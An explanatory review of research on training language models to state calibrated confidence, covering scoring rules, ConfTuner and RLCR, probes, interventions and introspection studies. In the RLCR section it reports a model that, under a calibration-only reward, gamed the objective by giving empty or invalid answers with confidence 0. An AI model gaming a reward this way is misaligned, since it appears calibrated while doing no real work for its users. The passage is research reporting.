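# Does Better-Calibrated Confidence in Fine-Tuned Language Models Reflect a Change in Their Internal States?

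## What does it mean to train a model to state its confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It can write a number for how likely its own answer is to be right, which researchers call its stated (or verbalised) confidence. Most models state numbers that are too high. Since 2022 several groups have trained models to state more accurate ones, usually by correcting or rewarding the number according to whether the answer was right.

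Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give an example of the result in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Before training, the model answered Lisa Levin, with a confidence of 0.95. After training, it answered David W. Schiedek, with a confidence of 0.25. The winner was Annick Bricaud. Training did not correct the model's answer, but the lower confidence gives a reader good reason to check it.

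The model's new stated confidence, 0.25, is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the network improved too, because four different changes would each produce the same number. The model may simply pick lower numbers than before, or it may have learned that it usually gets questions about obscure prizes wrong. A signal of error that the network already computed may now influence the number it states, or the network may now compute something about its answers that it did not compute before.

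### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token position, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the list and mixes in information from earlier positions. Llama-3.1-8B, a model common in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token from them.

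The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The model writes "85" the same way it writes any other token, and nothing in the architecture ties that number to the chance that the model's answer is right.

Researchers can also read a model's confidence directly from the probability of its answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides that product by the total over all permitted options, so that the options' shares add up to one. Free-form answers are harder because the same answer can be phrased in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Damani and colleagues found that a model that reasons in writing before it answers usually commits to an answer during the reasoning, which inflates that answer's probability.

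A third method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the probability the model assigns to the reply "True" P(True). Xie and colleagues use "Yes" and "No" instead, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two probabilities. The last method asks the model the same question many times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and counts how often the answers agree. This measures output consistency. It needs no access to probabilities, but it requires generating a full answer for every sample.

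The network's computation depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its layers use to transform hidden states. Pre-training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token over a huge body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Many confidence studies use a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which takes less compute. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536. These additions can still shift every hidden state downstream of them, because they sit inside the layers.

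Researchers train a probe to find out what information a hidden state contains. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden state h at one layer and position, label it by whether the model's answer was right, and fit a small classifier to predict the label from h. A linear probe has the form σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe predicts correctness on new questions, the hidden state carries information about correctness, whether or not the model uses it when stating its confidence.

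### How to score confidence

A model states a confidence p in each answer, and the outcome y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for each value of p, a fraction p of the answers given that confidence are right. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values.

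A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then try to solve them. It solved 9 of the 87 problems that remained after an audit.

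| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the last column, with each group weighted by its size. If group k holds nₖ of the N answers, with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

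ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

which here comes to 0.513. The value depends on how one draws the groups. Khaitan and colleagues use five bands, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use ten of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

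Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and ChatGPT's forecasts scored 0.351. The score mixes calibration with discrimination. Among answers that share one confidence p, of which a share a are right, it equals (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a gets closer to 0 or 1, so its average across groups falls as the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

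AUROC measures the sorting alone. Take a right answer and a wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ · Pr(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The forecasts in the table reach 0.714, which is respectable given how far off they are. Dividing every forecast by six, a factor chosen with hindsight, would lower their mean from 0.617 to 0.103, the share the model solved. ECE over the same five groups would drop to about 0.06, but AUROC would stay at 0.714 because dividing every forecast by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

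A model's confidence can also be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and says 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Damani and colleagues found something close to this in a model they trained only for correctness on factual questions, which gave confidences of 85 to 100% on everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-reasoning questions, because it got about 90% of them right. They attributed this to a coincidence between the model's fixed habit and an easy test. Among the models they trained on mathematics, the one trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.13 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.34 for the one trained for calibration.

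Some studies report the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness instead. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and like AUROC it ignores a uniform shift or rescaling of the numbers. Comparisons need care when the way of reading confidence changes along with the training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, for example, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) being a study of models trained to predict their own accuracy, r rises from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure comes from confidence in words and the second from a linear probe.

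### Three ways to train it

Supervised training needs a target confidence number for every answer, but datasets only mark answers as right or wrong, so researchers have to construct the target. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets used in earlier work: the model's average accuracy over a group of similar questions, the agreement among several of its responses, or a model's judgment of how confident a response sounds. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to give the target number when it states its confidence.

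The choice of target partly determines what the model can learn. If the target is the average accuracy on a type of question, all questions of that type have the same target, so the model learns about types rather than individual questions. If the target is agreement among samples, the model learns to predict how consistent its own answers are, and consistency is high even when it makes the same mistake every time. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute. SaySelf, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compare with theirs, draws 100 responses per question.

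Xie and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training on right-or-wrong labels needs no such target. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label) is smallest on average when the model gives "right" a probability of q, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to the confidence token itself. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". At that position the method takes the model's scores for the tokens 0 to 100, converts them to probabilities w₀ to w₁₀₀, and computes

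loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. For a wrong answer, the loss is 0.98 if all the weight is on 99 and 0.0025 if it is all on 5. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected loss from stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, so the expected loss is smallest when all the weight is on the number nearest to q. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

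Training used rank-8 LoRA on about 2,000 questions with one answer each, and took four minutes on four GPUs. The questions come from HotpotQA and require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. On held-out HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

In another comparison, Li and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a new output layer for confidence, starting from a copy of the model's own, so the hidden states could not change. Averaged over five question sets, AUROC was 0.59 for the untouched model, 0.66 for the frozen model with the new layer, and 0.67 for ConfTuner; ECE was 0.28, 0.13, and 0.11, respectively. Roughly four fifths of the gain was therefore possible without changing the hidden states. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to training that makes the final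 hidden state preserve more of the information about confidence. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the hidden states.

Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. The model writes many responses to a question, each response earns a reward, and the training makes high-reward responses more probable. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which pays a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation and takes no account of confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from it, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence p. The reward is

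R = y − (p − y)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − p)², which is 2p − p², and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has chance q of being right, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p² = q² − (p − q)²

In the last form, the squared term is zero when p = q, so the average reward is highest there. With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40 and stating 0.5 gives 0.45. The maximum is q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

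Changing the reward can easily remove that second property. When Damani and colleagues used the Brier penalty without the point for correctness, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. A logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit, can cause the same failure even with the point for correctness. In a toy guessing game, the model trained with this penalty answered "−1", an invalid choice, with confidence 0 almost every time, but this failure did not occur on HotpotQA.

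The derivation gives the best number to state for a given q, but it doesn't show how well the model can tell one q from another. Suppose half the questions have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.3. A model that can't tell them apart does best by stating the average, 0.6, which gives an average reward of 0.36. A model that can tell them apart gets 0.45. Finer information therefore raises the reward, whatever its source. A model that recognises the hard half by its subject matter gets the same reward as one that detects its own errors.

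The HotpotQA training set for RLCR contained a source of the first kind. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary the uncertainty. The trained model's AUROC was 0.80 on held-out questions with a similar mix and 0.69 on questions with both paragraphs in place. The difference suggests that part of its skill was noticing missing paragraphs. On the complete questions, it still did much better than the model trained with the correctness-only reward. Their accuracy was about the same (62% against 63%), but its ECE was 0.03 against 0.37, and the correctness-only model's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, it kept most of the improvement in ECE, scoring 0.09.

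RLCR also made the model's stated confidences more consistent with each other. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the confidences a model gives to different answers over repeated samples should add up to at most 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but still exceeded it on other question sets, though by less than after correctness-only training. This consistency among outputs could arise with or without more consistent hidden states.

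Training can also combine these routes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a supervised stage that shapes the range of confidences a model tends to state, followed by reinforcement learning.

### From 2022 to the current models

Early researchers mainly asked whether models had usable confidence at all. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models of up to 52 billion weights assigned well-calibrated probabilities to lettered multiple-choice options, and that calibration improved with size. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. In a footnote they conceded that such a model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. The same year Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned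 GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

How well recent models state their confidence without special training of this kind by outside researchers depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting AI-made portraits. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports about 98% confidence and 82% accuracy for the same model on questions it answered as an agent. The model's Ultra version overstated its accuracy by 51 points on the open problems in geometry. When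 models had to judge which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found almost no correlation between confidence and correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a correlation of only 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

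## What would separate a more consistent internal state from better-adjusted numbers?

In the oceanography example, training lowered the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.25. The smallest change that could do this is rescaling, in which the model still ranks its answers in the same order, from least to most likely right, but gives them different confidence numbers. Learned difficulty is a larger change. The model learns that it usually gets questions about minor prizes wrong, so it gives 0.25 to any answer to such a question, right or wrong. A gain that comes only from rescaling or learned difficulty is a surface calibration.

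In a readout change, the hidden states already distinguished wrong answers from right ones, and training lets that information influence the stated confidence. In a representational change, training makes the hidden states carry more information about whether the answer is right, or carry it more consistently.

The stated confidence is p = g(h), where h is the hidden state and g is everything the network does to turn h into a number. Rescaling replaces p with f(p), where f is an increasing function. Learned difficulty makes p depend only on the features of h that encode the kind of question. A readout change alters g so that p depends on a part of h that previously had no effect on it. A representational change alters h itself. In practice, an improvement in calibration can combine all four.

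A readout change differs from surface calibration because the model's stated confidence starts to carry information about the particular answer, and from a new internal consistency because the hidden states are no more informative than before. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a different task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, disturbed its hidden states at one of them without changing the text, and asked which sentence it was. Early in pre-training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The information in the hidden states had hardly changed, but the model had become able to report it. However, an artificial disturbance may be much easier to find than a factual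 error, and Rubin and colleagues warn that the model's answer need not draw on the features the probe uses.

A hidden state is a fixed function of the text and the weights, so strictly speaking, changing the weights can't add information about a given answer. Training can change where that information is and how easily a simple probe extracts it. Suppose the LoRA matrices move an error signal from the middle layers to the position where the model writes its number. A probe at that position will improve, but this is still a readout change, because a probe in the middle layers would have done as well before training. It would be evidence of a representational change if the best probe anywhere in the trained model beat the best probe anywhere in the original.

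### Why the training objective can't separate them

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same reward as RLCR. That reward depends only on the model's stated confidence and whether its answer is correct, so a model that recognises hard topics can receive the same reward as one that detects its own errors.

Guo and colleagues approximate a small step of this training as

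π_new(z | x) ∝ π_old(z | x) · exp(η · r)

where π is the probability that the model writes response z to question x, r is the reward, and η is the size of the step. The formula gives the texts that become more likely, but it leaves open how the network comes to produce them. They therefore ask whether their gains reflect "more than surface-level reward optimization", and examine the hidden states to find out. Their conclusion is that training sharpened a structure the model already had, which would be closer to a readout change than to a new representation.

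More precise targets don't remove the ambiguity. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, the target for each question was the exact probability that the original model gave the correct option, rather than a label of right or wrong. A model that learned only the average for each topic would still be penalized for missing the differences within a topic, so training pushes it to distinguish those questions. It could use the wording of the questions to do that, as well as its own state.

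Rescaling alone can't improve how well confidence scores rank forecasts, so a better ranking must have some other cause. Scores can also show when rescaling would be enough. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe on its hidden states. The two ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756, but the stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 against the probe's 0.044. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Lowering the high numbers would close much of the calibration gap, so the gap doesn't show that the hidden states ranked forecasts better than the stated numbers did. On questions from Al Jazeera, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587, and rescaling would have helped much less there.

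### What "consistent" can mean

A model's answers are consistent in one sense if they are concentrated, meaning that it gives nearly the same answer every time. For a question with M options, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* measures this as

C = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

and qⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j. C is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one has all the probability. A model that puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others scores 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its chance of answering correctly is 0.01.

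Consistency can also mean that a model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, and a probe's reading agree, but they often don't. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sum averaged 0.74 when they read the model's confidence from the probability of the token "yes", and 1.05 when the model wrote its probabilities out. Agreement is a weak sign of a better internal state, because researchers can impose it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an accuracy signal from the hidden states and steers the stated number to match.

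A third sense is coherence, which requires confidences in related claims to obey the rules of probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two such requirements. Confidences in all the possible answers to a question should add up to one, and confidence in the answer to a two-step question should be consistent with the confidences in its steps. The paper treats these requirements as separate from calibration, discrimination, and invariance to rewording.

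Stability, the last sense, means that a model's confidence in a claim should stay the same when someone rephrases the claim or asks again later in the conversation without adding anything relevant. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) gives a precise test for simulated agents that revise an opinion after seeing the opinions of others. The test replaces the claim with its opposite and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. If the agent's revised probability was 0.7, it should now be 0.3.

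Researchers can measure concentration, coherence, and stability from outputs alone, so an improvement in any of them leaves open what happened inside the network.

### Calibration does not imply coherence

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 for half of a large set of claims, and 80% of those are true. It states 0.4 for the other half, and 40% of those are true. It then states 0.4 for the negation of every claim. The negations are true 20% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, which averages to 40%, so the model is perfectly calibrated on both the claims and the negations. Yet its stated confidences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, rather than 1.

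Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that calibration implies coherence only on average. A calibrated model's average confidence in a set of claims equals the share that are true, and the shares for claims and their negations must add up to 1, as the averages of 0.6 and 0.4 do here. The numbers in an individual pair can still fail to add up to 1, because ordinary calibration compares each number only with the outcomes of answers that got the same number. Someone who saw both numbers could estimate more accurately, since if the claim got 0.8, its negation is true 20% of the time, not 40%. Kato calls the stricter standard, which takes all the related answers into account, joint calibration.

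Coherence doesn't imply calibration either. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every claim and 0.1 to its negation is coherent, even if most of the claims are false.

Kato's result also shows which kinds of incoherence count against calibration. Li, He and Li tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. A calibrated model could have gaps of that size if those above and below 1 cancelled out. But Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 1.14 on average, which calibrated probabilities can't do except through sampling error.

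Incoherent outputs don't prove that the internal state is incoherent. The model in the negation example may have one steady estimate for each claim but state a number that reflects it only when the claim isn't negated. Changing the readout could fix this without changing the estimate.

### Standards for belief and introspection

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something in a hidden state a belief. Accuracy requires that a probe's readings of it are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires that the readings follow the rules of logic and probability and stay consistent when the wording changes. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading works across subjects. Use requires that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output.

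None of these is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes that classified sentences as true or false from hidden states with more than 80% accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, which the original sentences lacked, accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy much the same logic as truth. Use is hard to test without knowing how the model turns beliefs into text.

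These requirements fit trained confidence imperfectly. The accuracy requirement concerns questions the model should get right, but confidence matters most on the questions it gets wrong. A representation of how hard a question looks could also be mistaken for a representation of correctness if the hard questions in the data are the ones the model gets wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein also decline to say how a model's beliefs before and after a change in its weights should relate to each other, which is the comparison a study of fine-tuning has to make.

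Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four criteria for counting a model's report on its own internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different state would produce a different report. The state must influence the report internally, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier text. Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, which means the model must register something about its state before describing it. A state that only makes the word "love" more likely doesn't meet this last criterion, even if the model writes "I am thinking about love".

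Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models by adding the vector for a concept to their hidden states and asking whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect, and that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation.

A confidence number isn't obviously a report on an internal state. It estimates whether an answer is right, and a model can make a good estimate from the topic. An RLCR model's number may also depend on the analysis the model wrote beforehand, just as an outside reader's estimate would. If so, the number would be just as useful, but it would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

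Grounding is hard to establish after fine-tuning. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the example of a model fine-tuned to take risks. The same training may also teach the model that it is risk-seeking, and it would keep reporting this even if the preference disappeared. Similarly, confidence training could teach a model that it is usually wrong about minor prizes. This learned difficulty would make its reports accurate without making them depend on how the network processed a particular answer. Interventions on hidden states can also mislead, because a vector for low confidence may only make low numbers more likely.

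In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. In earlier experiments, models could predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues matched that performance with simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings. They also argue that a model that detects an injected vector may only be detecting that something is unusual. In their tests, four open models often mistook a manipulated prompt for an injection.

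Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They also found that injecting random vectors as large as the concept vectors produced about as many reports as injecting nothing, which counts against a general anomaly detector. That result may not hold in every setting, because OLMo located random vectors 32.6% of the time, about three times chance, in one of Rubin and colleagues' settings.

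Much of this dispute doesn't affect the question about calibration. A representational change requires the model to have better information about whether its answers are correct, and it could gain that without representing its own representations. Privileged access to its own states does matter, because a model could learn which questions are difficult without it.

### What each explanation predicts

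Probes need the most care. Researchers should train a new probe on each version of the model, since an old one can fail simply because the hidden states have shifted. Rubin and colleagues trained probes on randomly initialised networks, then froze the probes. These located the disturbance in 21 to 29% of new numbered lists but fell to chance when the numbers were removed. That drop doesn't show that the information was gone. An untrained network is also a useful baseline, since a probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time from OLMo's hidden states before any pre-training.

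Interventions test whether the stated number depends on a signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used four kinds on Google's Gemma 3 27B:

- Steering adds a direction associated with high or low confidence.
- Patching restores one original hidden state in a run where the answer has been corrupted, to test whether that state is enough to recover the confidence.
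- Noising replaces a state with an average one, to test whether the model needs it.
- Swapping inserts a state from a different question.

Replacing the state that followed a high-confidence answer with one that followed a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence in the high-confidence answer, although the text was unchanged. This is good evidence that the state carries information about confidence, but the low-confidence answer may have belonged to a harder question. A test to separate a readout change from learned difficulty should swap states between right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

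Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it tests for privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, on tasks such as naming a particular word in a reply before writing it. In a test of confidence, the other model should see the same questions and answers, along with a record of which earlier answers were right. Without that record, the first model could predict better only because it had learned which questions it finds hard.

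The table shows what to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole gain. "Kind" means a group of questions with similar subject matter and difficulty.

| Explanation | AUROC | New probes before and after training | Interventions on hidden states | New formats | Prediction by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Unchanged, apart from ties | Equally good | The same signals affect the number, on a new scale | Little gain where the model doesn't use the trained numbers | Matches the gain by adjusting the old numbers |
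| Learned difficulty | Rises over mixed questions, but not within a kind | May improve over mixed questions, but not within a kind | Signals of the kind of question move the number; swaps within a kind do not | Can carry over for familiar kinds, but weakens on unfamiliar ones | Matches the gain, given the same text and records |
| Readout change | Rises within a kind, to about the level of the best old probe | Best probes equally good; a probe where the model states its number may improve | A signal that existed before training now moves the number | May stay with the trained format, if only that format uses the new route | Falls short if the signal is specific to the model |
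| Representational change | Rises within a kind, and can exceed the best old probe | Best new probe beats best old probe, including within a kind | Removing the new information removes the gain | Should appear in every format that draws on the changed states | Falls short if the new information is specific to the model |

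## How far can the scores improve with no change inside the model?

Rescaling and learned difficulty can each greatly improve most of the usual scores, as two invented sets of 100 answers illustrate.

### Rescaling alone

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 58 right, and states only three different confidence levels. Training doesn't change the answers or their ranking by confidence, but it replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that are right.

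| Answers | Right | Share right | Stated before | Stated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

ECE falls from 0.277 (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.30) before training to 0 afterwards. The Brier score falls from 0.282 to 0.140, and the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.65.

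AUROC doesn't change. There are 58 × 42 = 2,436 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,809 of these pairs and the same confidence in 478. Counting each tie as half gives (1,809 + 239) / 2,436 = 0.84 before and after.

Correlation changes because the rescaling is uneven. The original model's confidence differed by only 0.01 between a group of answers that was 90% right and a group that was 30% right. Widening that gap to 0.60 makes the relation between confidence and correctness much closer to linear, although the order stays the same.

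The Brier score splits into parts that show what has improved. If all the answers in group k have the same confidence cₖ, a share aₖ of them are right, and the overall share right is ā, then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. The third, called uncertainty, depends only on how many answers are right. In the example, the score is 0.142 − 0.104 + 0.244 = 0.282 before training and 0 − 0.104 + 0.244 = 0.140 afterwards. The whole improvement comes from the calibration term. Resolution stays at 0.104 because the same answers are grouped together.

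Resolution also limits the correlation, r. When each group's confidence equals its accuracy, r is √(resolution/uncertainty), here √(0.1036/0.2436) = 0.65, and no other three confidence values give a higher r. Researchers can calculate this limit from the original model's answers and check whether a trained model exceeds it. Without that check, a rise in correlation, such as the one in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, could come from rescaling alone.

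A rise in AUROC rules out rescaling less cleanly when the original model rounds its numbers. If the model in the example had rounded 0.94 up to 0.95, its AUROC would have been 0.66. Training that only stopped the rounding would raise it to 0.84. Rescaling the rounded numbers could not produce this gain, so it counts as a readout change, but a trivial one. Rounding is common. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of confidences stated on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values. A fairer comparison would use the original model's average confidence, with each number weighted by the probability the model gives its token.

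### Learned difficulty alone

Suppose a model answers 50 questions from an easy subject, getting 90% right, and 50 from a hard subject, getting 30% right. Before training, it outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every question. After training, it outputs 0.9 for the easy subject and 0.3 for the hard one.

ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, and the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. This time resolution also rises, from 0 to 0.09, and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.81. The correlation, which is undefined when every confidence is the same, reaches 0.61. But within each subject every answer still has the same confidence, so the model's confidence cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

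Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for separating the two kinds of comparison:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, 750 of the 2,400 pairs do, so λ is 0.31. AUROC within subjects is 0.50, and AUROC between them is 0.95, because in most of the between-subject pairs the right answer comes from the easy subject and the wrong one from the hard subject. The weighted average is 0.81.

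Pooling can even give the higher AUROC to the model that is worse at separating right from wrong answers within each subject. A second model with the same accuracy might, in both subjects, give high confidence to two thirds of its right answers and only a fifth of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.73 both within each subject and overall, lower than the overall 0.81 of the model whose confidence depends only on the subject. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse rankings in this way and reports pooled AUROC only for completeness.

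Calibration scores also don't show whether a model has only learned how hard each subject is. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that confidence was higher in domains where accuracy was higher. It computes each score within a domain and then averages over domains, because pooling can hide poor calibration in the hard ones. This gives a better summary, but the model that states its average accuracy in each subject as its confidence still has an ECE of zero in both subjects.

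### Scores within subjects and within questions

Computing AUROC within each subject removes the gain from matching confidence to the subject, but not the gain from matching it to narrower types of question. Within geography, for example, a model may have learned that it usually gets questions about capitals right and questions about rivers wrong.

Broad subject labels are also poor guides to which questions belong together. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores on this measure correlated no more strongly between subjects in the same domain than between subjects in different domains, with an average correlation of 0.173 in both cases. The pattern of a model's scores across six domains was also much less reliable than its overall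 score, so a study needs many questions per subject to compare subjects reliably.

The strictest version has the model answer the same question many times and compares only those answers with one another. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate it with two questions answered ten times each. The first has nine right answers, and all ten answers get a score of 1. The second has one right answer, and all ten get 0. AUROC is 0.9 over the 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

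They then tested five open models on mathematics and science questions, using four measures of how concentrated the models' token probabilities were. For all 20 combinations of model and measure, the scores were better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, every measure was close to chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. These measures don't use the models' stated confidence, but the same test applies to it.

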